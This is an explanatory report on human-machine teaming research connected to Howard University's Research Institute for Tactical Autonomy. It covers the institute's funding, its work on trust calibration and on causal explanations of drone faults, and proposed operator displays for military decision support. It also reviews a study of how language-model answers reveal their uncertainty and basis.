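# Human-machine teaming research at Howard University's Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy

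## The institute and what it means by human-machine teaming

The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy (RITA) is a research centre in Washington, D.C., that Howard University runs for the US Department of the Air Force. It works on machines, such as uncrewed aircraft, that can carry out parts of a military mission without constant human control. Human-machine teaming, one of its three focus areas, means arranging work so that people and autonomous systems share a task and adjust to each other. Many researchers call it human-autonomy teaming. Much of the difficulty is on the human side. An operator may have seconds to decide whether to go along with a machine whose reasoning is hard to follow, and may have to direct several such machines.

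RITA is a University Affiliated Research Center (UARC), a university-run centre with a long-term Defense Department contract to maintain expertise in a particular field. (The department now also uses the name Department of War, as do RITA's newer pages.) According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Howard University selected to lead 15th University Affiliated Research Center*, the Air Force and the Defense Department announced their plan for the centre in June 2022, invited proposals that September and chose Howard to lead it on January 23, 2023. Howard became the first historically Black university to lead a UARC, and RITA became the Department of the Air Force's first UARC. RITA's consortium includes eight other historically Black institutions: Jackson State, Tuskegee, Hampton, Bowie State, Norfolk State, Delaware State and Florida Memorial universities, and Tougaloo College.

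The Air Force gave the centre educational goals as well as technical ones. It wanted more autonomy researchers and at least one university in the group to rise within five years to the top research tier of the Carnegie Classification, the standard ranking of American universities by research activity. Howard reached that tier in February 2025, as RITA noted in its review of the year.

### Funding and the life of a project

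Published figures for RITA's budget differ. *Building the UARC*, in Howard's magazine The Dig, describes a five-year, $90 million contract that brings in $18 million a year. At the launch, the trade magazine Microwaves & RF reported $12 million a year. Actual commitments have been well below both figures. The Defense Department's award notice describes an indefinite-quantity contract, under which the government may spend at most $90 million. The government commits money only when the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) issues a task order, which funds a single project under the contract. The first task order came with $2,967,271.

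By early 2026, according to the contract tracker HigherGov's *FA955023D0001*, the laboratory had issued task orders worth $27.4 million and had obligated, or legally committed, $13.6 million of that, which is between $4 million and $5 million a year over three years. HigherGov values one order, for running the centre, at up to $14.2 million, about half the total. It covers staffing, finance, information technology and facilities, and leaves roughly $13 million for everything else.

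Sonya T. Smith, a mechanical and aerospace engineer, is RITA's executive director. RITA announced the appointment in May 2024, and Howard University's *Leadership & Staff* page lists Smith in the post. Donnell Walton is deputy director and chief technology officer, according to RITA's 2026 news pages.

Projects begin with research requirements that AFRL's technical directorates, each responsible for a field such as munitions, send to RITA, according to the UARC's manager, Tim Williams (Sprague, 2024, *AFRL chief scientists welcome HBCU partners to advance tactical autonomy*). In the first round, in 2023, two AFRL scientists asked colleagues for topics, and Howard was to show the list to the consortium. Researchers at the member universities would then pick topics and write proposals, and AFRL's technical contacts would help choose among the proposals. RITA's *Capabilities brief* (2025) describes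 a similar four-stage process for new sponsors: a planning meeting, a planning document, a white paper (a short written pitch) with a review, and a formal proposal and award.

The winning university's principal investigator then works with a technical contact at AFRL. Under the original plan, the two jointly present their progress to a board of advisers led by the Air Force's chief scientist. RITA also holds an annual programme review with its sponsors. The laboratory receives what Williams calls "recommendations and solutions". Neither AFRL nor RITA includes open publication in the steps it describes, and Williams expected some of the applied research to need security clearances and a secure workspace. Both facts probably help explain why so little of the work is public.

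### Delegated authority and the three focus areas

On its research page, RITA defines tactical autonomy as autonomous systems that serve a wider strategy while acting with "delegated and bounded authority of humans". Under this definition, a person holds the authority, delegates part of it to a machine and sets limits on its use. Other Howard researchers, Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), define the term by ability in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, as the capacity of autonomous systems to decide and act in real time in complex, changing environments. A system may meet the second definition but not the first, such as a drone that is able to follow a vehicle across a border but does not have permission to do so.

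RITA's stated objective is to have systems that work "with minimal supervision from human operators" in unpredictable places, across air, space, cyberspace, land and sea. The limits matter more with so little supervision, because someone has to set them well beforehand and notice when the machine is about to reach them.

The institute divides its research into three areas. Trust in mission autonomy concerns reliable shared understanding with autonomous systems on missions where an enemy may be jamming signals or degrading sensors. Collaboration between platforms concerns how different machines work together, including the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to fly missions with crewed fighters. Human-machine teaming covers trust, shared perception, joint reasoning and adaptation between people and machines. The areas overlap, since RITA's description of platform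 collaboration includes collaboration between humans and machines, and trust appears under teaming as well as under its own heading. Research relevant to the operator can therefore fall under any of the three.

### The teaming loop

In a simple case of human-machine teaming, an operator supervises an uncrewed aircraft that is searching a road for a particular truck. The aircraft's software processes the camera feed, marks a likely match and recommends a lower pass. The display also shows the machine's state, including its confidence in the match, its remaining fuel and any failing sensors. The operator weighs the recommendation against what else they know, then either delegates the descent to the aircraft within set limits or overrules the recommendation. The outcome changes the scene on the ground and the operator's opinion of the machine, and both affect the next recommendation.

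Reliance is whether the operator accepts, checks or rejects the machine's output. Trust is the attitude behind that choice, and the two do not always match. For example, an operator short of time may accept a recommendation they have doubts about.

Trust calibration means matching the operator's trust to what the machine can do, so that the operator accepts good outputs and rejects bad ones. A machine's average accuracy is a poor guide for this. Suppose the software marks 100 trucks, 80 in clear air, where it is right 95 per cent of the time, and 20 in haze, where it is right half the time. It makes 4 mistakes in clear air and 10 in haze. An operator who knows only that the software is right 86 per cent of the time has no reason to treat one mark differently from another, but one who knows about the haze can check those 20 marks and, if the checks are sound, catch 10 of the 14 mistakes without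 checking the other 80 marks.

In its 2025 brief, RITA publicly commits to "calibrate human-machine trust" across the national security enterprise, and it lists real-time trust estimates among the products it wants to deliver. The brief does not define these estimates. They could measure how much the operator trusts the machine, perhaps from behaviour or heart rate, or how much trust the machine deserves in present conditions. Calibration needs some version of both, because it means bringing the operator's trust into line with the trust the machine deserves.

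Operator oversight is the ability to understand, approve, redirect or stop an autonomous system in time to affect what it does, so a stop command that reaches an aircraft after it has acted does not count. Hagos and colleagues include the same idea in what they call delegated autonomy, in which the machine decides within predefined rules while people can still monitor it, intervene and override its decisions.

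Oversight depends in turn on situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator can see the truck on the screen without realising that it is an ambulance or that it will reach a crowded market within a minute. RITA wants to improve situation awareness and reduce the operator's mental workload, but these aims can conflict because each extra report from the machine takes attention, even though it may be useful. Hagos and colleagues warn of this overload and recommend that the system filter and rank what it shows. Oversight then depends partly on the filter, because an operator cannot easily question a judgement about something the display left out.

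### An early framework from Howard

The November 2024 paper by Hagos and colleagues is an early attempt by Howard researchers to combine these parts into one design, a framework with four components.

The first is trust and transparency. The paper calls for explanations by sight, sound and touch, with the level of detail suited to the operator's expertise and the time available. It also calls for a mechanism that adjusts the machine's autonomy according to the operator's behaviour, the machine's performance and the stakes of the mission. In its search-and-rescue example, a system gains autonomy and needs less human checking if it stays accurate, but comes under closer supervision if it misclassifies targets.

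Function allocation, meaning who does what, would also shift during the mission with the operator's stress and workload. The machine might take over threat assessment at a tense moment, while a decision that could lead to civilian deaths would stay with a person. For situational awareness, the paper proposes merging radar, satellite and ground-sensor data into one picture and finding some way to compare the machine's view of events with the operator's. The ethical component would offer the operator lawful options, including non-lethal ones, and record what the person and the machine each contributed to a decision.

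The paper does not test its framework, which it draws from a review of literature published up to May 2024. Its military examples are illustrations. It leaves developing and validating the ideas to future work, and recommends pilot programmes that would measure task completion, operator feedback and legal compliance. The paper is a conceptual proposal that is useful as a list of parts but gives no reason yet to think that they work together.

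The trust mechanism in particular needs a test. Calibration usually means adjusting the person's trust to suit the machine. Hagos and colleagues mostly adjust the machine's freedom, based partly on the operator's behaviour and bodily signals. But an operator who calmly accepts a bad recommendation may look much the same as one who calmly accepts a good one. Unless the system has an independent check on its own accuracy, it could be given more autonomy because the operator is complacent. Hagos and colleagues also name performance as an input, which would help where the system learns quickly whether it was right, but on many missions it would not find out quickly. They give no formula for weighing the inputs against each other. Shifting threat assessment to the machine when the operator is under stress raises a similar worry, since a stressed operator is badly placed to check the result.

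### What RITA has published, and whose work it is

RITA's research page lists only five publications and three conference presentations, dated 2024 to 2026. The entries closest to the teaming problem are three 2026 publications, still to appear, by Atul Rawal and N. Ahmed of RITA's headquarters on causal explanations for autonomous systems. A Howard paper deals with a network gateway for drones. The other four entries come from Delaware State and Tougaloo and involve electroencephalography, the recording of electrical activity in the brain. One gives numerical methods for simulating it, two deal with classifying recordings (one of them in relation to Parkinson's disease), and one compares the brain's response to music in two tunings. Brain recordings could one day help to estimate an operator's workload, but none of these titles concerns operators. The list is incomplete, since other pages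 on RITA's site name further papers, including one from Bowie State, written with an AFRL co-author, on intercepting a moving target.

RITA held its first symposium, organised with AFRL, on April 7–9, 2026, in Burlingame, California, as part of the spring series of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society. Rawal led the organising, with Simon Khan of AFRL. RITA's programme, *Advances in AI-Enabled Tactical Autonomy*, lists 30 papers in six sessions. One session covered decision-making and human-AI collaboration and included a Howard group's design ideas for augmented-reality displays. Other papers covered robotic furniture repair and 3D printing. Inclusion in the programme is weak evidence that a paper belongs to RITA's research, because the topics varied widely and the programme does not list the papers' affiliations or funders.

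Those details have to be checked paper by paper. Rawal's papers list RITA's headquarters as the affiliation, so they count as work by RITA staff. Papers by principal investigators are harder to classify, because these researchers are professors at the member universities and may hold other grants. Qiang Le, a RITA principal investigator who spent two decades at Hampton, presented a symposium paper on path planning with an AFRL engineer. The paper is probably linked to RITA, but only its acknowledgements could show which grant paid for it. The framework by Hagos and colleagues is Howard work from outside RITA. Their funding came through the university's Defense Department centre of excellence in artificial intelligence and machine learning, under a contract with the Army Research Laboratory, and they do not credit RITA.

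Individual researchers can also have more than one role. RITA's *Researcher Spotlight* profiles Armisha Roberts, a research scientist employed by Howard whose work at RITA is meant to help people in combat make timely decisions under stress. Roberts also co-authored a symposium paper on computer vision at sea, but the programme does not show which of her two roles it came from.

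## Calibrating trust by explaining machine faults

Without a cue such as the haze in the truck example, an operator who tries to act on a machine's average accuracy can make more errors than one who accepts every output. Suppose the machine is right 80 times in 100, and that accepting a wrong output and rejecting a correct one both count as errors. An operator who accepts everything makes 20 errors. One who tries to match trust to accuracy by accepting a random 80 per cent of outputs will, on average, accept 16 of the 20 wrong ones and reject 16 of the 80 correct ones, a total of 32 errors. To make fewer than 20 errors, the operator needs a cue about which outputs are wrong.

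The cue also has to be fairly accurate. Suppose accepting every output would produce 20 errors, and a warning light comes on for 20 of the outputs. If 12 of those are wrong, rejecting all 20 reduces the total to 16 errors. If only 8 are wrong, rejecting them raises the total to 24, although the operator could still use the light to decide what to check. Rejecting a flagged group reduces errors only when more than half of its outputs are wrong. The threshold for rejection changes when wrongly accepting an output and wrongly rejecting one are not equally harmful. An operator approving strikes, for example, should reject a recommendation at a much lower chance of error.

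### Trust, reliance and what experiments measure

The standard account of the problem comes from the human-factors researchers Lee and See. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* quotes their definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* describes two ways calibration can fail. Overtrust can lead people to accept bad recommendations (misuse), and distrust can lead them to reject good ones (disuse).

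According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), a typical experiment varies how trustworthy a system is and records how much people rely on it. But people can follow a good system more often merely out of compliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore adopts a stricter standard that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. The operator above who accepted all 100 outputs would fail this standard, despite making fewer errors than the one who chose at random.

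RITA's staff have described trust more in terms of safety and adoption. Shannon Arnold, a senior research scientist at RITA, said in an interview on its news pages that trust means being able to use a system without fear that it will "do something destructive or harmful to the operator". Arnold thinks military leaders will not deploy technology they find threatening, a form of disuse that wastes the investment in it. Arnold also wants a human in the loop who understands what the system intends and can intervene, which requires the operator to notice when a generally safe system is wrong.

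Trust can rise and fall with a machine's reliability without improving performance. In *Team and Individual Trust Progression for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, 22 teams worked with robotic combat vehicles in a mission simulated in Minecraft. Trust in the vehicles was lower in phases when breakdowns delayed the mission, and it recovered in later phases without them. An abstract in the National Science Foundation's paper repository describes another experiment, in which 30 teams of three flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft while the experimenters introduced failures. One member of each team secretly played an autonomous agent. Training on the agent's shortcomings made trust steadier over time, but those teams did no better than the control group. Teams trained in coordination photographed targets faster and overcame more failures.

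*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), a study by Australian university and defence researchers, tested the operator's choice more directly. In the first of two experiments, 73 students each completed 150 missions, choosing the better of two uninhabited vehicles with help from a recommender that was right 80 per cent of the time. A basic display showed how the recommender weighed travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. A fuller one also showed its calculations, including which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. If the recommender overlooked a condition, the symbol for that condition appeared on the map but not on the fuller display's graph, so an attentive participant could catch the mistake.

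Participants accepted 92 per cent of correct recommendations with the fuller display, compared with 88 per cent with the other. They were no better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, and their bias towards agreeing grew. Letting them choose the display for each mission did not help either. The experiment mixed the two displays, which may have kept people from learning to use the fuller one. The second experiment, with 88 students, gave each display its own block of missions, but the study as a whole still found only faster decisions and no gain in accuracy. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their studies of this task, the fuller display did improve accuracy, reduce workload and raise trust, which suggests that the benefit is real but unreliable.

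### A causal graph of an engine failure

RITA's main published approach to the trust problem is to explain the machine's faults to the operator. Rawal (2026), in *Causal Learning for Fault and Anomaly Detection in Unmanned Aerial Systems*, argues that ordinary fault detectors find statistical patterns that accompany failures but don't show why the failures occur. A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, could show the operator which part of the aircraft is deteriorating. That would be the kind of cue needed in the 80-in-100 example, because an operator who knew that an airspeed sensor was faulty could discount recommendations that depend on it. The paper is a proof of concept that uses public flight data, and it names no funder.

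Those data come from Carnegie Mellon University. *ALFA* (Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer, 2019) describes 47 autonomous flights by a modified model aeroplane with a two-metre wingspan and one electric engine. In 23 of them, the researchers disabled the engine by a command from the ground station. A safety pilot could take over at any time, which restored the engine. These 23 flights, one of which Rawal used, include on average about 99 seconds before the failure and 16 seconds after it.

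Rawal first combined the aircraft's telemetry, its stream of sensor readings and control signals, into a single table, matching readings by nearest timestamp because the instruments record at different rates. Each row described one moment in the flight, and an extra column marked rows before the engine failure as normal and those after it as failed.

Some quantities of interest were not in the telemetry, so Rawal calculated stand-ins, or proxies, for them:

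- lift proxy = airspeed² × sin(pitch angle)
- thrust proxy = 0.5 × throttle + 0.5 × commanded airspeed

A third proxy combined roll, yaw, rotation and sideways acceleration into an index of stability.

Rawal then applied the PC algorithm, named after its developers, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables. It deletes a link if the two variables are unrelated or become unrelated once it holds one or more other variables constant. Finally, it determines the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can.

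A case with three variables shows how a deletion works. Suppose throttle and airspeed have a correlation of 0.7, airspeed and altitude also have a correlation of 0.7, and throttle and altitude have a correlation of 0.49. Throttle and altitude are clearly related, so their link survives the first round. The algorithm next calculates their partial correlation, which is what remains of the relationship when airspeed is held constant:

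(0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0 / 0.51 = 0

Airspeed accounts for the whole relationship between throttle and altitude, so the algorithm deletes the direct link between them, leaving throttle – airspeed – altitude.

Correlations in real data are rarely exactly zero, so Rawal used Fisher's Z test to decide which are close enough to treat as zero. The test converts a correlation r into ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) and multiplies the result by √(n − k − 3), where n is the number of rows and k the number of variables held constant. Rawal chose the 0.05 level, which keeps a link if the product is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 100 rows, the correlation of 0.49 gives about 5.3.

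The direction of the links is harder to establish. The three correlations fit a chain from throttle through airspeed to altitude, but they fit equally well with the reverse chain or with airspeed driving both throttle and altitude. Rawal used knowledge of flight to interpret the directions and left any links that violated known physical laws out of the final diagram.

The resulting graph has two main routes to engine failure. One runs from throttle through thrust, airspeed, lift and altitude to engine failure. In the other, motion and attitude readings feed the stability index, which has its own arrow to engine failure. No arrows leave engine failure, which Rawal interprets as a sign that failure is often the end of a gradual decline that an operator might notice and interrupt. On this interpretation, the second route shows that instability can cause failure without any loss of propulsion.

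### Whether the arrows show causes

Someone on the ground disabled the engine, so neither low altitude nor instability caused this failure. The researchers may have waited for a safe height before sending the command, but that would not help an operator understand why engines fail. For this flight, the arrows into engine failure point the wrong way, because losing the engine removes thrust and the aircraft then loses speed or height.

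The labelling helps explain how the graph could reverse this order. Every row after the engine stopped is labelled as a failure, including those in which the aircraft is sinking, so low altitude becomes associated with failure. The PC algorithm ignores the order of the rows, so it cannot use the fact that the altitude fell after the engine stopped. A search for early warnings would have to use only the rows before the failure, and in this flight a sound method should find none.

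Rawal calculated the thrust proxy from throttle and the lift proxy from airspeed, so two of the five arrows in the main chain are true by arithmetic. The thrust proxy also misses the engine failure it is supposed to help explain. When the engine stops, an autopilot trying to recover speed would probably hold the throttle steady or raise it, so the proxy would stay high while the real thrust disappeared. With throttle and commanded airspeed held constant, the thrust proxy cannot vary, so its partial correlation with any other variable is undefined.

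Fisher's Z test assumes that each row is an independent observation. But flight data are autocorrelated, so each reading closely resembles the one before it, because an aircraft changes little in a twentieth of a second. Suppose 100 seconds of flight yield 2,000 rows but only as much information as 100 independent ones. With one variable held constant, the test would keep a link for any partial correlation above about 0.04, when the threshold should be about 0.2, so it would keep many links that arose by chance. Matching by nearest timestamp can make this worse by copying a slow instrument's reading into several rows. The test also suits the failure label poorly, because it is meant for continuous, roughly bell-shaped data and the label changes only once.

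Rawal does not report the number of rows of data or list the links left out of the diagram. This makes it hard to tell what the data added to existing knowledge of flight, and the main chain is close to what an engineer might have drawn without any data.

Rawal acknowledges several limits. The PC algorithm assumes that the data include every common cause of the variables, but these data omit factors such as weather disturbances and sensor drift. Several graphs can fit the same data, so Rawal presents this one as a plausible explanation, not ground truth. The proxies are simplified, and combining the readings may hide rapid changes or feedback loops. All the evidence comes from one failure on one type of aircraft. Rawal recommends using more missions and testing the graph through simulation or deliberate intervention.

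The ALFA data contain such interventions, because the researchers imposed the faults themselves. Comparing the seconds after each of the 23 engine failures with similar moments in normal flight would show how an engine failure changes the telemetry. The graph would then have arrows from engine failure to its effects, which a display could use to diagnose a failure, for instance when airspeed falls although the throttle is high. *TGTV* (2026), another attempt at interpretable fault detection, uses far more of the collection, with 36 flights that had faults and 10 that did not. It analyses the readings in four-second windows, preserving their order. Keipour and colleagues also proposed measures for comparing detectors, including false alarms and the delay before detection. Rawal's paper reports none of these, so it does not yet show that causal learning detects faults better than the methods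 it criticises.

### Whether an explanation would help the operator

No operators took part in Rawal's study, so its effect on trust is untested, and the same is true of the real-time trust estimates that RITA has promised. Rawal's three papers with N. Ahmed may go further. The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy gives their titles and venues, without abstracts, on its research page:

- *Causal Learning and Explainable AI (XAI) for Trustworthy Tactical Autonomy*, for a conference on human-computer interaction
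- *Causal Learning & Explainable AI for Situational Awareness in Unmanned Aerial Systems*, for CogSIMA, a conference on situation management
- *A Causal Explainability Framework for Trustworthy Mission Autonomy*, for a defence conference run by SPIE, the optics society

The page still marks all three as "to appear", although the SPIE conference took place in late April, according to the dates in *Assurance and Security for AI-enabled Systems 2026*, a notice from the online security-research network SoS-VO.

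The titles suggest that the work combines causal graphs with explainable AI, methods for showing how a model reached its output. An earlier paper by Rawal, Raglin and colleagues, *Robust, fair, and trustworthy artificial reasoning systems via quantitative causal learning* (2023), compared the features that causal analysis and explainable AI each identified as important. Agreement between the two would be reassuring about the model, but it would not show that a person can use the explanation to catch a mistake.

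Recent experiments give reason for caution about using explanations to calibrate trust. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, or separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both. Participants who saw only the overall verdict were right 61.8 per cent of the time and those who saw everything were right 66.9 per cent of the time, so both groups would have done better by accepting all the advice.

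People who saw explanations followed correct advice 74.6 per cent of the time, against 69.9 per cent without them. They rejected wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time, against 40.0 per cent without explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. The separate verdicts did clearer harm, lowering the rejection of wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement between the two verdicts did not indicate whether the AI was right, but participants still treated it as proof that the AI was right. An informative diagnosis might do better. Still, an operator who sees several sensors supporting one conclusion in a causal graph could make the same mistake, particularly if the sensors share a fault.

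Results from tasks closer to RITA's work are mixed. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an automated aid advised people on which way to manoeuvre. When the aid was wrong, they followed it 60.6 per cent of the time with an explanatory display and 51.3 per cent without one, a difference that was not significant. They followed it more often when it was right, so they were noticing some of its errors. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues studied uninhabited vehicles and found that a more informative display raised trust and sped up decisions. The extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* takes a more favourable view, arguing that showing a system's uncertainty and its reasons can improve calibration because people learn when to look more closely.

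Part of this variation may come from how easily the operator can check an explanation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports earlier findings that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting it. Rawal's full graph, with more than a dozen variables, would be hard to check in flight. Arnold's standard is technology that an 18-year-old soldier can use. A short message that airspeed is falling despite high throttle would be easier to check, because the operator could compare it with the instruments. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* similarly suggests that a recommendation with a brief reason, a confidence level and the next action may be more useful under time pressure than an exhaustive explanation.

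To test whether causal explanations calibrate trust, RITA would have to give them to operators during simulated faults, with some of the diagnoses wrong, and compare the results with those from a plain fault alarm. It would need to count accepted wrong diagnoses and rejected correct ones separately, since operators could agree with the system more often either because they judge its diagnoses better or because they simply comply.

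## How operators receive and overrule AI advice

A fault warning competes for the operator's attention with everything else on the display, and its form and position affect whether the operator checks it in time. In 2026, Howard University's Human-Centered AI Institute published three papers on this problem. One proposes a display that turns a language model's answers into military symbols, another proposes a display that sorts alerts by urgency, and the third studies how people judge a language model's answers.

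The papers' link to RITA is indirect. Gloria Washington, a co-author of all three, directs the institute and is also a RITA principal investigator, according to a RITA profile. The group presented work at RITA's April symposium. But all three papers credit the same Office of Naval Research grant, and none credits RITA.

### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

Both displays build on a Navy programme of the 1990s called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which the Office of Naval Research also funded. The Navy started it after two disasters in the Persian Gulf, as Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) recount in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*. In 1987 the commander of the USS Stark judged an approaching aircraft harmless and held fire, and the aircraft attacked the ship. A year later the commander of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake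 and shot down an airliner, killing everyone aboard.

The programme's researchers first studied how experienced officers decide, and found that officers rarely compare a full list of options. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that in 87 per cent of the exchanges about what was going on, officers matched events to something they had seen before. In another 12 per cent, they built a story to explain unfamiliar evidence.

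The researchers designed a display around both habits. One panel supported quick recognition by plotting an aircraft's height and distance over time against the range of its weapons and the ship's. Another, for doubtful cases, listed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment and the assumptions behind it.

Eight expert teams then tried an early version in a simulator. Each team ran two crowded, ambiguous scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the new display added. With the display, teams identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early and midway through a scenario, but not late in it. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats and spent less time passing basic sensor data by voice. The display made no difference to how often they warned a suspicious aircraft or illuminated it with radar. Morrison and colleagues could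 not tell which panels produced the gains.

They also say in their abstract that the display contributed to lower workload, but they report no measure of workload. The Howard paper on alerts, *Design Considerations for Augmented Reality Supported Tactical Decision Making Systems* by Smarr, Davis and colleagues, nevertheless cites the reduction as a finding of the Navy study. The Navy did plan to measure workload. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, a 1999 paper by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a final experiment that would combine the display with training and include a standard workload questionnaire. The paper reports progress to that point but no results.

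Officers in the simulator asked to be able to override the display's threat assessments and its ranking of targets. Morrison and colleagues connect this to how officers reason, which is by settling an intermediate question, such as how urgent a target is, and using the answer to think about the next one. A wrong ranking that an officer cannot change therefore affects every later step.

### Turning a model's answer into a symbol

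Language models answer in prose, which takes time to read. In *Symbolic Mediation of Language-Based Decision Support in Tactical Contexts*, Nias, Baddol and colleagues propose showing an answer's main points as military symbols, with the full text beside them. The symbols come from MIL-STD-2525, the US military's standard set, but the design allows new ones.

An invented case shows how the system would work. An operator asks about a vessel approaching a supply ship, and the model answers that the vessel, eight miles to the north, is a hostile patrol boat closing at 20 knots. A parser picks out the vessel and what the answer says about it. A second module arranges this as attributes:

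- type: patrol boat
- affiliation: hostile
- position: eight miles north
- status: closing

A rule then matches a hostile surface vessel to a red diamond, the shape the standard assigns to such vessels. Finally, the system confirms that the information is complete and certain enough, and displays the diamond.

The model might instead answer that the vessel may be a patrol boat, and that it is hostile if it is the one another ship reported that morning. The parser finds the same vessel in the same place, but the vessel's type is uncertain and its affiliation is conditional, so the check fails and the operator sees only the text.

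Nias and colleagues argue that a missing symbol is itself useful, because it signals to the operator that the answer is ambiguous or incomplete. That works if the operator notices the gap, but on a busy map a vessel without a symbol could look like empty sea. The military standard already has a symbol for a vessel of unknown affiliation, and showing it in such cases would be safer than showing nothing.

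The check is less likely to catch a mistake that the system states confidently. The paper gives no threshold for the check and no method for calculating confidence. If the system looks for words such as "may" and "if", it will stop an answer that expresses doubt but pass a wrong one that sounds certain. In the first case above, the red diamond would still appear even if the vessel were a fishing boat. The text beside it would help little, since it comes from the same model and would repeat the error.

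Nias and colleagues have not tested the system with operators, in live or simulated conditions, and do not claim that it improves decisions. In the Howard design, a language model summarises the data and a set of rules then selects from the summary. By contrast, the Navy's designers decided that their system should not filter or heavily process the data, so that officers would keep as much of the decision as possible.

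### Five tiers of alert

The second design is for augmented reality, in which a headset lays digital information over the user's view of the world. An alert can appear where the user is already looking, so they don't have to glance at a phone or screen, but it can also cover something they need to see. Smarr and colleagues therefore place alerts near the edges of the view and make them more intrusive as they become more urgent.

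| Tier | Position | Colour | Sound | Acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most urgent) | Bottom centre | Red | Alert sound | Required |
| 2 | Bottom centre | Grey, with a blinking border | Less alarming sound | Required |
| 3 | Right side | Yellow | Calm cue | Not required |
| 4 | Right side | Grey | Calm cue | Not required |
| 5 (information only) | Right side | Grey | None | Not required |

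Smarr and colleagues sort alerts into tiers because a single style of alert, or a simple split between urgent and not urgent, would either overload users or hide information that later becomes critical. A routine status report may need no action now but still matter to the next decision, so the lower tiers keep it available. Users can expand these alerts to read them in full, sort them by time or tier, and resize or collapse the panel that holds them. Tier 3 alerts also have a timer showing how long they have been waiting.

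Tier 2 is mostly grey and the less urgent tier 3 is yellow, so a user who goes by colour could attend to them in the wrong order. A required acknowledgement shows only that the user dismissed the alert, which someone under fire may do without reading it. The paper gives no rule for assigning alerts to tiers, although a wrong assignment could hide an important warning in a collapsed panel. Neither this design nor the symbol display is described as letting the operator correct the machine's classification, which the Navy's officers asked to be able to do.

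When the paper appeared, Smarr and colleagues had not yet evaluated the alerts but planned to examine their usability and their effects on decisions and mental workload. The institute's project page, *Extended Reality for Assisting with Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describes this project and the related work on language models but gives no results for either.

### How well polished answers show their basis

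The third paper, *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, reports data, but not on operators' decisions. In it, Nias, Aryal and colleagues present Project Comprehension, a method for examining a language model's answers after the fact. Their prompts included naval decisions, such as whether an approaching object counts as a ship under standard procedures and whether to fight or retreat from an enemy vessel. Raters scored 240 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The raters judged how a decision-maker would probably interpret each answer, not whether it was correct.

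The answers came across as plausible and usable, with average scores between 3.4 and 4.2 for plausibility, actionability, support for understanding and whether the answer merited a follow-up question. They scored much lower for communicating uncertainty (2.2) and for "grounding transparency" (2.4), which means showing the sources or assumptions behind a claim.

Nias and colleagues then combined plausibility, actionability and support for understanding into one measure of surface quality. This measure correlated moderately with grounding (0.54), although *Beyond Accuracy*, a poster on the project by Watson, Yankey and colleagues, describes the link as weak. About 35 of the 240 answers (14.6 per cent) looked good on the surface but did little to show their basis. An operator might accept such an answer without realising there was anything to check.

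That figure is uncertain because the raters agreed poorly. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the six scales scored between 0.04 and 0.23, and grounding scored 0.13. Nias and colleagues interpret this as real ambiguity in the answers. It could also mean that the scales are unreliable, in which case some of the 35 answers were included by chance. The reported numbers are also slightly inconsistent, since 960 ratings of 240 answers would be four per answer, but the paper gives an average of about 3.25 raters.

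Even so, the low score for uncertainty matters for the symbol display. If language models' output seldom expresses uncertainty clearly, a check that relies on such expressions will seldom withhold a symbol.

### Minimal supervision and bounded authority

Better displays are of limited use to an operator who cannot act on what they show. The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy aims for minimal supervision, and its definition of tactical autonomy includes bounded human authority. The two are compatible if supervision means the attention a person gives the machine while it runs, and authority means the right to set its limits and withdraw its permission. An operator who forbids the truck-hunting aircraft to fly below 500 feet, and can count on its software to enforce the limit, does not have to watch its altitude.

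A standard model in human-factors research, which Nias and colleagues cite, helps to show how far this can go. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each one to a different degree. For choosing and acting, the scale runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the person. Three of the middle levels matter most here:

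- level 5: the computer acts only if the person approves
- level 6: the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time
- level 7: the computer acts, then informs the person

The aircraft could search the road and analyse the images with almost no supervision while its descent stayed at level 5. The operator would have little to do for most of the flight but would still control the descent, which is the step that matters. This is probably the easiest way to reconcile RITA's two statements. As with any filtered display, though, the more of the analysis the machine does, the less the operator's approval serves as an independent check.

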